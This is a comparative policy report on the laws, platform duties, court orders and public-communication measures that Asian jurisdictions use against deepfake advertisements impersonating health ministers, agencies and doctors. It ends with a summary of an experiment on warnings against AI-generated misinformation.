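Li did not have to sue. The regulator only had to establish that the endorsement was false and that the product was not a medicine. An official could report a fake in the same way, at no cost, and could also cite a breach of Article 9, which does not protect news anchors. An official who wants compensation or an apology would still have to bring a civil case.

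The sum is close to the least the law allows. The fine for a false advertisement is normally three to five times what the advertiser spent on advertising. If nobody can calculate that spending, or it is clearly too low, the minimum fine is 200,000 yuan, according to the text of Article 55 quoted by Huainan Administration for Market Regulation. The minimum matters because an AI video can cost almost nothing to make. The Huainan office, in Anhui province, did not apply it in its own case. It fined the advertiser, who had cooperated, 120 yuan, three times the advertising cost.

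Across China, regulators handled 22,185 cases of illegal online advertising in the first three quarters of 2025 and imposed 111 million yuan in fines, according to Digital Policy Alert's *General Administration of Market Supervision published enforcement actions against illegal online advertising* (2025). The average was about 5,000 yuan a case, and the Beijing company paid roughly 40 times that.

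Other cases resemble the variants of the test case. The Guangzhou Administration for Market Regulation reports a fine of 210,000 yuan for a health company that invented links to state bodies, including certification by a National Health Commission television channel. The company showed no official's face, so this is the closest precedent for the advertisement that uses only a logo. Bird & Bird describe a fine of 1.2 million yuan for a company that used AI to create "inheritors" of an ancient remedy in advertisements for a medical device. That was six times the fine for copying a real anchor, but this company had also published its advertisements without the required approval. In Foshan, regulators ruled that advertisements for sweets featuring an AI copy of Wen Tiejun, an academic known for his work on rural China, broke the law because he had neither appeared in them nor given permission,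 CCTV reported in May 2026.

A Chinese regulator could reach all these sellers. SAMR's *互联网广告管理办法* (2023), the national market regulator's rules on internet advertising, apply to advertising activity inside China. A regulator could argue that they cover an advertisement bought abroad but shown to Chinese users, but it would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no assets in the country. Pursuing the platform would be more practical. China blocks Facebook and Instagram, so a foreign seller would have to use a domestic service such as WeChat or Douyin, and DLA Piper (2026) tells advertisers that the authorities expect platforms to enforce the advertising rules themselves.

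### Taiwan's duties for platforms

Taiwan's Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act, passed in July 2024, regulates platforms that sell advertising, starting with Google, LINE, Meta and TikTok. *Online Advertising Platforms' Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan*, a guide by the law firm Winkler Partners, explains how the Act works.

Before an advertisement runs, the platform must verify who is publishing it and who is paying for it, with stricter checks for riskier customers. The advertisement must name both. If it shows a person's likeness made with AI or deepfake technology, it must disclose that. If the law requires prior approval, as it does for medicines, the advertisement must display the permit number. The seller in the test case has no permit, so a platform could reject the advertisement without checking whether the minister's likeness is fake.

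Once the platform learns of a suspected scam, or receives a notice from police or another competent authority, it has 24 hours to remove or block the advertisement. It must also suspend the account and give investigators the advertiser's details. A platform that fails to do so can be jointly liable with the advertiser for victims' losses. Buyers of the pill could then claim the full amount from Meta, which neither American law nor the EU's new payment rules would normally allow.

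*Fake Doctors Selling Medicine Online for Fraud*, from Taiwan's National Immigration Agency, describes a person with a chronic illness who answered a fake medical advertisement, paid nearly NT$200,000 (about $6,000) for unlabelled medicines and ended up in hospital. The patient paid cash on delivery, so a bank would have had no transfer to stop. If the platform had missed its deadline for acting on that advertisement, the Act would have let the patient sue a company able to pay damages.

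The duties to verify and name advertisers began on 1 January 2025, a month after advertisements impersonating Chang Shan-chwen appeared on a page run from outside Taiwan. A seller abroad can still try to pass the checks with a front company or forged documents.

### The fines on Meta

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs first fined Meta in May 2025, at NT$500,000 for each of two advertisements that did not name the advertiser and funder. In June it fined Meta another NT$15 million (about US$500,000) over 23 cases, citing a "major systematic oversight", according to Taipei Times (2025).

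In August 2025 the ministry fined Meta NT$2.5 million for removing 77 Facebook advertisements too late, or about NT$32,000 each. The Taipei city government had reported these and another 1,686 violations in which the advertisement lacked proper details of the advertiser, according to TVBS, a Taiwanese broadcaster. Meta therefore had more trouble with the duty that applies before publication than with the removal deadline. The city was looking for fraud, so these figures are weak evidence about ordinary advertisements.

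In August 2026, Taiwan fined Meta NT$5 million twice on the same day. One fine concerned the handling of scam advertisements. The other, which is closer to the test case, concerned the disclosure of likenesses made with AI, according to SETN's news report *涉違詐防條例挨罰千萬*. Meta replied that it had dealt with more than 99% of reported links within 24 hours, and that it labels advertisements made with its own AI tools and those in which it detects industry-standard signals from other companies' tools.

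Opposition legislators called the fines too small. They said the ministry's fines averaged NT$31,000 a case, although the law allows up to NT$100 million, and that scams had cost the public NT$164.3 billion in two years, according to SETN's *詐騙2年狂撈1643億！藍營批Meta賺黑心錢*. The legislators have a political interest in criticising the ministry, but their average is close to the figure for the 77 late removals.

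*Ministry of Digital Affairs Strengthens Efforts to Combat Fraud at the Source*, published by the Taiwanese ministry, reports that Meta removed 10.9 million scam advertisements in Taiwan between March 2024 and mid-July 2026, more than 12,000 a day. Nobody has published a comparable count of the scam advertisements that stayed up.

### Fraud and fake doctors in Taiwan

Taiwan's Criminal Code punishes fraud more heavily if the offender acts in the name of a government agency or public official. Shan's *Legislature passes stiffer jail, fine for deepfake fraud* reported that in 2023 the legislature added fraud that uses computer-generated images or voices, with up to seven years in prison and a fine of up to NT$1 million. A deepfake of a serving minister selling a useless pill falls into both categories. The advertisement with only a logo still counts as fraud in an agency's name, and a deepfake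 of a former minister still counts as fraud using computer-generated images or voices.

Taiwan passed amendments in December 2025 that raised the penalties for large frauds. Frauds of NT$1 million or more now carry three to ten years in prison, and offenders who surrender and fully compensate their victims within six months can receive a lighter sentence (Taipei Times, 2025). That incentive could get buyers their money back, but only if Taiwanese police can reach the offenders.

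Taiwan's Physicians Act allows only licensed people to practise medicine or use the title of physician. Officials considered using it against "Doctor Chen Chi-ming", a probably AI-generated YouTube presenter who claimed that a Taipei hospital had found a three-month cure for diabetes. The channel had more than 23,000 subscribers at one point. Lin Ching-yi, a deputy health minister, said its creator might have broken the Act by posing as a doctor without a licence, according to Taipei Times. The Act is better suited to invented doctors than to faked ministers, because a minister's authority comes from public office.

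The vaccine warning largely escapes these laws because nobody pays to run it or loses money from it. The minister can sue over misuse of their likeness. Taiwan's Communicable Disease Control Act also punishes harmful falsehoods about epidemics with a fine of up to NT$3 million, although a court would have to decide whether that covers falsehoods about vaccines.

### Hong Kong without a deepfake law

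Hong Kong has no statute on deepfakes, so an impersonated official's first recourse is the Personal Data (Privacy) Ordinance. *Containing risks of abusive or malicious deepfakes*, guidance from Hong Kong Polytechnic University, explains that making or sharing a deepfake without consent may break two of the ordinance's principles, one requiring fair collection of data and the other forbidding its use for a new purpose. The Privacy Commissioner can order a person who breaks them to stop, and ignoring the order is a crime. The official can also sue for distress. But these remedies are hard to use against an anonymous seller overseas, and they do not protect a department's logo.

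Medical advertising law is stronger. The Undesirable Medical Advertisements Ordinance bans advertisements that offer to treat certain diseases, including high blood pressure, whether or not the medicine works. A first offence carries a fine of up to HK$50,000 and six months in prison. The ban applies whether an advertisement imitates the former official or uses the Department of Health's logo. The department enforces the ordinance and is also one of the bodies that forgers imitate. When advertisements with its logo offered free insurance instead of medicine, the ordinance did not apply, and the department went to the police.

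A separate law on trade descriptions prohibits false claims that someone has approved a product, punishable by up to five years in prison. The law fits the phrase "ministry approved" well. None of these laws sets a deadline for a platform to remove the test case.

### South Korea's AI law and its plan for fake experts

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies that offer generative AI must tell users that they are using AI and label its output, and they must clearly disclose realistic synthetic sound, images and video. The Act also applies to conduct abroad that affects people in South Korea. But it regulates businesses that develop AI or provide services with it, and an advertiser who only uses a video generator normally counts as a user. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year while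 companies adjusted. In the test case, the Act's duties therefore fall mainly on the company that provides the video generator, rather than on the person who faked the minister.

The government tried to close that gap in December 2025 with a plan aimed at AI-made experts and deepfaked celebrities in food and drug advertisements. Anyone who makes or posts an AI-generated advertisement would have to label it, and platforms would have to make sure they did. A regulator would review suspect advertisements for food and medicines within 24 hours, and could ask platforms to block the most dangerous ones before finishing the review. The food and drug safety ministry had found more than 96,000 illegal online advertisements for such products in 2024. Much of the plan required new legislation, so a complainant would need to check which parts have taken effect.

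Existing medicines law covers the test case. The Pharmaceutical Affairs Act bans advertising a medicine before the ministry has approved it, and bans material that could make people think a doctor or anyone else vouches for its effects. "Anyone else" includes a minister who is not a doctor. The rules on food advertising are narrower because they name particular professions, and a seller could argue that an avatar belongs to none of them.

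South Korean courts also protect a person's image as part of human dignity, so serving and former ministers have a claim. A 2022 amendment to the unfair competition law protects the name, likeness and voice of well-known people, but only where these have economic value, so it is more useful to singers than to civil servants.

### Japan's drug law and its seven-day rule

Japan's right of publicity comes from court decisions rather than a statute. In the *Pink Lady* case of 2012, brought by a pop duo over magazine photographs, the Supreme Court held that people can object when someone uses their name or image solely to exploit its power to attract customers, as in advertising. A seller who uses a minister's face to sell pills is plainly exploiting that power, even if the minister has never sold an endorsement. A separate right against the unjustified use of one's image covers a fake vaccine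 warning. The Supreme Court has not ruled on AI copies of a voice.

Japan's Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Act forbids anyone, including affiliates and agencies, to advertise an unapproved medicine. It also treats an advertisement as misleading if it suggests that a doctor or someone else has guaranteed a medicine's effects. Offenders face up to two years in prison or a fine of up to 2 million yen. In 2020 police in Osaka arrested employees of both the seller and advertising companies over a supplement that supposedly cured liver disease.

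The health ministry, which the impersonated minister heads, can order the advertiser to stop advertising an unapproved medicine and ask an internet company to remove the advertisement.

The platform law, in force since April 2025, requires the largest platforms to run a clear complaints procedure, employ people who know Japanese law and publish their removal standards. When someone complains that a post violates their rights, the platform must normally decide within seven days and explain any refusal. It does not have to remove the post. A seller may run an advertisement for only a few days, so it may end before the platform decides.

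The health ministry may have its own remedy for the vaccine warning, because Japanese criminal law punishes people who obstruct others' work by spreading falsehoods. After the 2016 Kumamoto earthquake, police arrested a man who had falsely posted that a lion had escaped from the city's zoo, which then received a flood of calls. The ministry could make the same complaint if calls from frightened parents filled its telephone lines.

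### Duties before and after publication

The table concerns a serving minister in the test case.

| Jurisdiction | Before publication | After a complaint | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Approval for medicine advertisements; AI labels; ban on using officials | Regulator fines the seller; platform must act on a notice | Seller abroad may have no assets in China |
| Taiwan | Platform verifies advertiser; disclosure of AI likeness and permit number | Removal within 24 hours; platform can share liability to buyers | Seller may use a false identity |
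| Hong Kong | Ban on advertising treatments for high blood pressure | Prosecution or privacy order | No fixed deadline for platforms |
| South Korea | AI companies label output; medicine needs approval | Fast review in the government's 2025 plan | AI Basic Act does not bind an ordinary advertiser |
| Japan | Ban on advertising unapproved medicines | Platform answers within seven days; ministry can request removal | Platform may refuse |

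A ban or labelling duty that falls only on the advertiser does little to prevent publication of a fake, because fraudsters ignore it. Taiwan's checks are more promising because the platform must carry them out. The 1,686 advertisements without proper details show that this duty works only if regulators enforce it. Once a fake is online, the 24-hour rule is the better protection, though the fake may reach thousands of people within an hour.

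### Removal powers and censorship

The strongest objection to China's approach is that the authorities use the same regulatory system against speech they dislike. In September 2025, the month the labelling rules took effect, China's internet regulator began a campaign against "maliciously provoking negative emotions". Bird & Bird's list of the campaign's targets includes invented emergencies, but also pessimism and the one-sided amplification of negative cases. A parent who described a child's real reaction to a vaccine could fall into the last category.

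Chinese police also punish people for spreading rumours. China Daily reports cases in Shanxi province that included two AI-generated fakes, a video of a fire at a concert venue and an article about a fatal road accident. But police have treated a true warning as a rumour too. In January 2020 they reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor in Wuhan, for telling colleagues about a new illness that resembled SARS. The illness was Covid-19, which killed him a month later. The authorities withdrew the reprimand only after his death.

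Democracies can misuse such powers too. In February 2024 South Korea's online content regulator ordered platforms to block a video in which Yoon Suk Yeol, then the president, seemed to confess to ruining the country. Its maker had spliced together clips from a real campaign speech, and the original title said the confession was imaginary. In December 2025 parliament passed a law allowing courts to make large online publishers that knowingly spread falsehoods pay up to five times the damage. Journalists' groups warned that powerful people would use the law to deter reporting.

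Taiwan's Act carries less of this risk because it covers fraudulent advertisements, not opinions about vaccines. But a platform can be fined for a late removal and is protected from claims over damage caused by complying, so a cautious company has reason to remove too much. Meta makes such mistakes even without a legal deadline. According to *台灣求職詐騙警示* (2026), a ruling by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation, Meta's systems took down a Taiwanese police force's warning about job scams in July 2025 and a human reviewer upheld the decision. In June 2026 Meta had to restore accounts it had wrongly suspended in Taiwan, and Focus Taiwan's *90 percent of suspended social media accounts restored* (2026) reports that it had dealt with nearly 90% of them. Neither error can be blamed on the Act without further evidence. But the same filters could remove a health ministry's post if it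 reposts a fake advertisement to warn the public.

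## What remedies exist in India, Singapore and the rest of Southeast Asia?

An official in India or Singapore can often get a deepfake removed without knowing who made it, because the authorities there can give orders directly to platforms. In the Philippines, Malaysia, Indonesia and Vietnam, the laws that best fit the test case are mostly criminal, so their effect depends on finding a suspect the police can reach.

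### India's deadlines for platforms

In February 2026 India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) extended its rules for online platforms to "synthetically generated information". Business Today (2026) reports that the rules require clear labels and permanent metadata. According to the legal publisher Chambers and Partners, large platforms must also ask users whether their uploads are synthetic, check the answers by technical means and label synthetic material. A seller who fakes a minister will lie when asked, so the rule depends on the platform's technical check.

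From 20 February, platforms in India had three hours instead of 36 to remove unlawful content, according to Outlook Business' *Social Media Platforms Get 3 Hours to Remove Unlawful, AI Content* (2026). The deadline applies to court orders and, according to Hairsine's *India tightens AI rules for social media platforms* (2026), to requests from the authorities. A platform that misses it can lose its hosting protection.

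The rules also give a platform two hours, down from 24, to act on an individual's complaint about electronic impersonation, including altered images. Serving ministers, former ministers and private doctors can all complain if they are impersonated, and so can someone acting for them. A ministry whose logo has been forged can't use this route because it is not an individual, but the government can send its own notice. India also has a law against using the state emblem to make something look official, with a penalty of up to two years in prison.

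Short deadlines do not stop an advertisement from appearing. In October 2026, eight months after the rules took effect, the Indian Cyber Crime Coordination Centre warned of deepfakes of Prime Minister Narendra Modi, the finance minister and several chief ministers. Advertisements on Facebook and Instagram used the deepfakes to promote fake welfare schemes, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Deepfake Ads of PM, CMS Used To Dupe Public* (2026).

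The three-hour rule also gives officials considerable power over speech, since they can send a notice without asking a judge. Platforms have little time to check whether a video that embarrasses a minister is genuine. X challenged the government's portal for sending such notices, but the Karnataka High Court rejected the challenge in September 2025. MeitY has since proposed strengthening platforms' compliance with its advisories and directions, and invited comments until 14 April 2026 in *Inviting feedback comments of stakeholders* (2026). Anyone relying on the rules should check whether the ministry has adopted that proposal.

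### The Drugs and Magic Remedies Act

The Indian law that best fits the test case is the Drugs and Magic Remedies (Objectionable Advertisements) Act of 1954. It forbids anyone to take part in publishing an advertisement that offers a drug for any of 54 listed conditions, including high blood pressure, diabetes and cancer. Its definition of an advertisement includes announcements made by "light, sound or smoke", which covers video. A first offence carries up to six months in prison, a fine or both.

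Like the other bans on medicines advertising, this one applies regardless of whether the video is fake or whose face it shows. The Act does not cover the vaccine warning.

Enforcement has been weak. In a case brought by the Indian Medical Association, the Supreme Court told the states in March 2025 to set up a way for the public to complain about these advertisements. The Act is also hard to use against a seller who lives abroad, although it could be used against a distributor in India who helped place the advertisement.

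### Suing people without names

Indian courts allow claimants to sue unknown people, usually under the name "John Doe". The claimant identifies the offending pages, asks for an order against whoever runs them, and adds the platforms as defendants so that the order binds them too.

Devi Prasad Shetty, a heart surgeon who had led the Indian state of Karnataka's task force for the third wave of Covid-19, sued unnamed Facebook pages in 2024 together with his hospital company. In *Dr Devi Prasad Shetty & Anr. versus Medicine Me & Ors* (2024), the Delhi High Court prohibited the defendants from exploiting his name, face or videos, including with AI. It ordered the platforms to remove the listed videos and disclose the names, addresses and telephone numbers they held for the uploaders. One defendant appeared through a lawyer and promised to remove the videos and not upload them again. This was a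 better result than most impersonated doctors get, but it depended on being able to find the defendant.

The judge let Shetty report new copies directly to the platforms while the case continued. If a platform doubted that a video was fake, he could return to court. He did not have to start a new case for each copy, but he or his staff still had to find them.

Six weeks later the same judge made a stricter order for Naresh Trehan, another heart surgeon. In the Delhi High Court case *Global Health Limited And Anr vs John Doe And Ors* (2025), Trehan complained of deepfakes in which he recommended natural remedies for prostate trouble and impotence, which are outside his specialty. One Facebook page, "Maria Ideas", had about 2,000 followers, but the videos had received more than 1.1 million views. The court gave the page's owner 24 hours to remove them, after which the platforms had 36 hours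 to do so. New fakes that Trehan reported also had to be removed within 36 hours. The platforms had to disclose the uploaders' details, including IP addresses, in a sworn statement.

Trehan's side learned of the page on 23 December 2024 and got the order on 8 January 2025. That is fast for a court, but an advertisement can reach many people in 16 days. Both orders were temporary and followed hearings at which most or all of the uploaders were absent. They show that a claimant can get an order against an anonymous page, but not that the platforms' records identified the people behind it.

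A serving health minister could ask for the same order, as Nitin Gadkari did over the ethanol videos. The ministry could also copy the two hospitals, which relied on registered trade marks as well as the doctor's likeness. A trade mark claim would help with the logo-only advertisement if the ministry had registered its logo.

### Singapore's orders to Meta

Singapore's Online Criminal Harms Act lets the authorities order a platform, company or person to restrict criminal material online. Koh (2026) explains in *OSRA, OCHA, POHA* that the authorities usually need reasonable suspicion of an offence, but can act earlier against scams, when they suspect that someone is preparing one. They can also require large services to change how those services work. In the test case, they could order the advertisement blocked and make the platform look for others like it.

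Police used the second power against Meta for the first time in September 2025. In the previous year they had disrupted about 2,000 Facebook advertisements and accounts that impersonated senior members of the government. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Issuance of Implementation Directive to Meta Under the Online Criminal Harms Act* (2025) describes an order to strengthen face matching and prioritise reports from users in Singapore. Meta had six days to comply or risk a fine of up to S$1 million (about US$780,000), plus up to S$100,000 a day if the offence continued after conviction. The ministry's *Whether Meta Complied with Implementation Directive* (2025) reports the minister's later statement that the authority would assess compliance after Meta submitted documents.

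Police then saw fewer fakes of the listed politicians but more of people outside the list, and issued a second order in January 2026 (Ministry of Home Affairs, 2026). It covers all other government office holders and people the police consider at high risk. The second group includes anyone who has reported being impersonated to the police, so a private doctor can get this protection without suing. A former minister or a senior health official who is not a politician could qualify in the same way. Meta also had to extend face matching to notable Facebook users in Singapore by 30 June. Both orders concern Facebook, so they would not cover the same advertisement on TikTok.

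Cases of scammers impersonating government officials fell 23%, from 1,772 in the first half of 2025 to 1,363 in the first half of 2026, according to *Online account mules face jail under new anti-scam laws* (Sun, 2026). All reported scams fell 14.4%. The orders may have contributed, but the figures for impersonation also include scams conducted through messages and don't show how many cases involved health.

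In August 2026 Singapore police issued a code that requires Facebook, Instagram and TikTok to verify advertisers against government records. The platforms have until 31 January 2027 to comply (Chee, 2026, *Social media platforms must verify advertisers’ identities under new Singapore code*). They must also block advertisements for financial services from firms without a Singapore licence. A similar check against the register of medicines would have blocked the advertisement for the blood-pressure pill.

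The rules on messaging help agencies more. In November 2025, police ordered Apple and Google to prevent people from posing as government agencies in iMessage and Google Messages, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Issuance of Implementation Directives to Apple and Google* (2025). A second new code, with the same January deadline, requires messaging services to stop people from using profile names or pictures that imitate the government. The code would cover a WhatsApp account with the health ministry's logo.

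Singapore's Parliament passed a further law on 9 September 2026 that raises the maximum penalty for platforms to S$10 million and lets the authority impose it without going to court. The law also allows a computer program, possibly using AI, to issue removal orders. The minister Goh Pei Ming said in September 2026, in *Second Reading of the Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill*, that the program would act only when it had identified scam content with high confidence, that the head of the agency would be responsible, and that people could appeal. But a program that mistakes a real health warning for a fake could block it when people need it. The *Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill* (Parliament of Singapore, 2026) provides that the law takes effect on a date the minister chooses, so a complainant needs to check whether it is in force.

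### Corrections under the falsehoods law

The vaccine warning is not used to sell anything, so it is probably not a scam. The Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act 2019 is the better tool. Any minister can order a correction if a false statement of fact has reached people in Singapore and the minister considers a correction to be in the public interest, which includes public health. The minister can require the person who posted the video to attach a notice linking to the facts. If that person is abroad or anonymous, the minister can instead order the platform to show the notice to users who saw the falsehood. The minister can also order the platform to block the video.

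The health ministry used the law's widest form of correction in May 2021, after claims about a "Singapore variant" of the coronavirus spread online. Facebook and Twitter had to show a correction to all their users in Singapore, whether or not they had seen the claim. The same method would suit an advertisement showing a fake minister if it had reached an unknown number of people.

However, a minister makes the first decision, and a court considers it only on appeal. The impersonated health minister could therefore order the correction personally. That is convenient when the video is plainly fake, but a dishonest minister could also attach an official denial to a genuine recording. A private doctor cannot issue an order and would have to persuade a minister that the fake mattered to the public.

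### The new Online Safety Commission

The Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act 2025 should eventually be the best route for that doctor. It created a commission that began work on 29 June 2026 and can order an uploader, group administrator or platform to stop online harm. Reporting is free. The commission can also help victims identify anonymous users they intend to sue, and the Act creates new civil claims against uploaders, administrators and platforms, according to the Ministry of Law's *The Online Safety Commission Begins Operations on 29 June 2026* (2026).

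The Act lists 13 kinds of harm, but the commission started with five, including harassment and intimate image abuse. It will later cover impersonation and abuse with "inauthentic material", the Act's term for deepfakes and similar content. Mothership (2026) reports that victims will be able to sue over both once those parts of the Act take effect. The commission handled more than 500 reports in its first two months, mostly about doxing (publishing someone's private details) and harassment (Zachariah, 2026). In mid-October its reporting service still covered only the first five harms.

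| Singapore law | Minister | Agency | Private doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online Criminal Harms Act | Face matching and faster review of reports on Facebook | Protection against fake government accounts in messages | Face matching after a police report, or as a notable user |
| Falsehoods law | Can order a correction | Must ask a minister | Must persuade a minister |
| Online Safety Act 2025 | Could complain as an individual once the impersonation rules begin | Not designed for agencies | Can complain once the impersonation rules begin |

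### The Philippine complaints

The Philippine health department has repeatedly said that it might press charges over fakes of its secretary, Teodoro Herbosa. Four sets of laws could support charges over different parts of the scheme.

The Cybercrime Prevention Act of 2012 punishes computer-related identity theft, meaning the intentional use of another's identifying information without the right to do so. It protects organisations as well as people, so the department could complain about the use of its name on an advertisement that doesn't depict anyone. The penalty is six to 12 years in prison, a fine or both, and is lower if no damage has yet occurred. The offence does not require a sale, so it could also cover the vaccine warning.

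Fraud charges fit a seller who takes money for a product that does not work. Prosecutors need buyers who can say that the fake endorsement persuaded them to pay, and the department cannot provide that evidence by itself.

Article 177 of the Philippine Revised Penal Code, on usurpation of authority, applies to people who falsely present themselves as government officers. It fits the sender of the text messages that asked for cash in Herbosa's name. Like similar laws elsewhere, it fits poorly when someone only publishes a video of the official.

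The simplest charge is advertising or selling an unregistered health product, because it requires no evidence about the video. The law on the Food and Drug Administration prohibits this, and the penalty is one to ten years in prison, a fine or both.

There is no public sign that any of the department's complaints has led to a prosecution. In April 2024 it threatened to file charges only if the posts persisted, according to the Daily Tribune. It took the firmer step of going to investigators the next month, but the police still needed a suspect. The department also cannot order a platform to block a video on its own authority. In 2014 the Supreme Court struck down a power that had let the justice department block online material without a court's approval.

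### Malaysia, Indonesia and Vietnam

Malaysia's Medicines (Advertisement and Sale) Act 1956 bans advertisements to the public that offer to treat certain diseases, including high blood pressure and diabetes. It therefore covers both the test case and the fake of the deputy health minister Lukanisman Awang Sauni, but the fines are only a few thousand ringgit, or around US$1,000. The Online Safety Act 2025, in force since January 2026, puts more pressure on platforms by requiring them to reduce users' exposure to harmful content, and it treats financial fraud as a priority.

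Article 35 of Indonesia's Electronic Information and Transactions Law forbids people to create or alter electronic information so that others will take it for authentic, and carries a maximum sentence of 12 years. It applies whether or not anything is sold and regardless of whose face appears, so it covers the advertisement, the forged notice and the vaccine warning. It would also have covered the re-voiced speech by the former minister Terawan Agus Putranto. Police used it in a comparable case in early 2025, when they arrested suspects in Lampung province over deepfakes of President Prabowo Subianto that offered fake government aid and persuaded victims to pay fees.

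Vietnam's Pharmacy Law forbids advertisers to exploit the name, image or reputation of a person or organisation to promote a medicine. The ban covers both a minister's face and a ministry's logo. Vietnamese courts have punished real endorsers severely. In November 2025 a court in Ho Chi Minh City sentenced a former beauty queen and two online celebrities to two years in prison for deceiving customers about vegetable gummies. All three had promoted the gummies under their own names, so investigators did not have to identify them.

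### Applying the law to the variants

The table names the most useful route for each advertisement or video.

| Country | Test case | Left office | Logo only | Vaccine warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Minister's complaint, with a two-hour deadline | Same complaint | Government notice; emblem law | Minister's complaint |
| Singapore | Scam order to the platform | Scam order; face matching if police consider the person at risk | Scam order | Correction order |
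| Philippines | Unregistered product; identity theft | Same | Same, with the department as victim | Identity theft |
| Malaysia | Ban on advertising treatments | Same | Same | Depends on the maker's intent |
| Indonesia | Article 35 | Article 35 | Article 35 | Article 35 |
| Vietnam | Ban on exploiting a name or image | Same | Same | Fines for false information online |

### When the maker is abroad

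Several of these laws extend to people in other countries. India's Information Technology Act covers offences committed abroad that involve a computer in India, and the Philippine cybercrime law covers damage to a person who was in the Philippines. But neither law allows Indian or Philippine police to carry out searches in another country.

In Trehan's case, the Facebook page appeared to be based in Kyiv. If Meta handed over an IP address that confirmed this, Indian police would have to ask the Ukrainian authorities which customer had used it. An informal request between police forces can produce a name, but a prosecutor usually needs a formal request, often under a mutual legal assistance treaty, to get evidence that a court will accept. A formal request can take months, and internet providers may delete their records in the meantime, so the first request should be to preserve the data.

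Countries often help with a foreign investigation only if the conduct is a crime in both places. Fraud and selling unapproved medicines usually are, but insulting a minister or spreading a falsehood about a vaccine may not be. A health ministry that wants foreign help should therefore base its complaint on the sale and provide statements from buyers. Foreign police have the least reason to act on the vaccine warning, because it had no buyers.

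Southeast Asian countries have had a regional treaty on legal assistance since 2004. The Philippines has joined the Budapest Convention, an international agreement on cybercrime under which members can ask each other to preserve data quickly. A newer United Nations convention opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025 and needs 40 ratifications to take effect.

The location shown on a page is also weak evidence of where its operator is. One of the pages in Shetty's case was called "QDD Milano Nightlife TV", which suggests that scammers may have bought or hijacked an existing page. Singapore's September 2026 law makes it a crime to supply an online account to someone who will use it unlawfully, with up to three years in prison and possible caning. This allows prosecution of the seller, who may be easier to find than the buyer. The offence applies abroad if it has a proven link to harm in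 Singapore, and the law presumes that a person who sold an account for gain knew of the unlawful purpose.

Courts can order platforms to act without anyone having to find the maker, but the orders may have only local effect. In 2019 the Delhi High Court considered videos based on a critical book about Baba Ramdev, a yoga teacher and co-founder of Patanjali, which sells traditional medicines. It ordered platforms to remove videos worldwide if they were uploaded from India, but only to block access from India if they were uploaded elsewhere. Facebook appealed. On that reasoning, an Indian court would block the test case only in India, because the seller placed it from abroad, and Indians living in Dubai or London could still see it. Worldwide orders also risk suppressing criticism, since the videos in the Ramdev case criticised a man with products to sell.

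Some of the people a foreign seller depends on are local. Victims of India's fake welfare schemes paid through UPI, the country's instant payment system, so police can trace the money to the accounts that received it. Sellers of pills also need a way to deliver them. The company behind the fakes of Salim Abdool Karim had a warehouse near Johannesburg, and a Philippine seller of unregistered capsules needs an importer or a courier. An importer or distributor can be prosecuted for handling the unregistered product even without knowing about the deepfake.

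## What can an impersonated authority do besides going to law?

A health agency can tell the public that a video is fake without waiting for a platform or a court. Even India's two-hour deadline for platforms starts only when somebody complains, and elsewhere Meta has taken up to two months to delete fake advertisements. Experiments suggest that a specific correction reduces a fake's influence but rarely eliminates it.

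### The first hours

The World Health Organization's method for handling false health claims also suits the impersonation of officials. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Experts disagree on how to fight AI disinformation*, describe it as listening for claims in circulation, rebutting them quickly and spreading the rebuttal through trusted local people. In the test case, ministry staff would listen by searching the platforms' advertisement archives for the minister's name and giving the public an address for reporting suspicious videos.

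Staff should save a copy of the advertisement and then publish a denial that covers the pill as well as the video, because a patient who learns only that the video is fake may still wonder whether the pill works. The denial should say that the regulator has not approved the pill, and that anyone who has stopped taking prescribed tablets should speak to a doctor or pharmacist straight away. If staff can find the original footage, they should publish it beside a still from the fake. They should not link to the advertisement, because that would send the seller more customers.

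At the same time, staff should report the advertisement to the platform and ask it to look for copies. The Philippine health department could write to Meta through a channel for large government agencies, and a ministry should arrange such access in advance. Only the platform knows which users saw the advertisement, so the ministry should also ask it to show them the correction.

Doctors and pharmacists need a short alert naming the product, because patients will ask them about it. A pharmacist can also ask customers why they have stopped collecting their blood-pressure tablets. Fact-checkers can reach people who don't believe the ministry. If they cannot find the original footage, they may get help from the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which the human rights organisation WITNESS set up in 2023. It puts journalists and fact-checkers in touch with forensic experts, according to Tech Policy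 Press' *Five Real-World Failures Expose Need for Effective Detection of AI-Generated Media*.

The ministry should already have a single web page listing its real accounts, telephone numbers and websites. A resident who receives a notice that a vaccination clinic has moved could then check it against those channels, even if a forgery would have no visible flaw. The page cannot settle every case, because a broadcaster may publish a genuine interview that appears on none of them.

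### Canada's advance warning

Agencies can also warn people before a particular fake appears. The Canadian Competition Bureau's *Watch out for AI-generated government impersonators* (9 March 2026) covers deepfakes of officials, imitation government websites, and calls or texts that use cloned voices or AI-written messages. The Bureau advises people to type official web addresses themselves instead of following links, check unexpected messages through official channels, and report impersonators.

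The Bureau lists visual signs of a fake, such as people who don't blink and strange shadows. But generators are improving, and a viewer who finds no such flaw may wrongly conclude that the video is real. The Bureau's better clue is a public figure promoting something they don't normally promote. This advice will last longer because it works even against a technically perfect fake of a health minister selling pills.

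The Bureau also urges caution about messages that press people to act quickly or sound like official announcements. But a genuine warning about contaminated water does both. A health agency should therefore tell people to check before they pay, hand over personal details or change their medication, and to follow easy precautions in the meantime.

### Corrections and advance warnings about text

*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches in two online experiments, with 603 and 620 US adults. The researchers randomly assigned participants in each to six groups of about 100. Most groups read a misleading article, assembled from ChatGPT's output, in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. The researchers chose economics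 partly because a false health article could have harmed participants. A control group read a text without the misleading claims. All participants then rated their agreement with statements about the theory from 0 to 10.

Before the article, one group read a passage explaining that AI tools repeat human biases and invent evidence, a kind of advance warning psychologists call "inoculation". In both experiments, the warning lowered people's trust in AI-generated information but did not significantly reduce the article's influence on their answers. ChatGPT's standard disclaimer that it can make mistakes had no significant effect on trust or on the article's influence.

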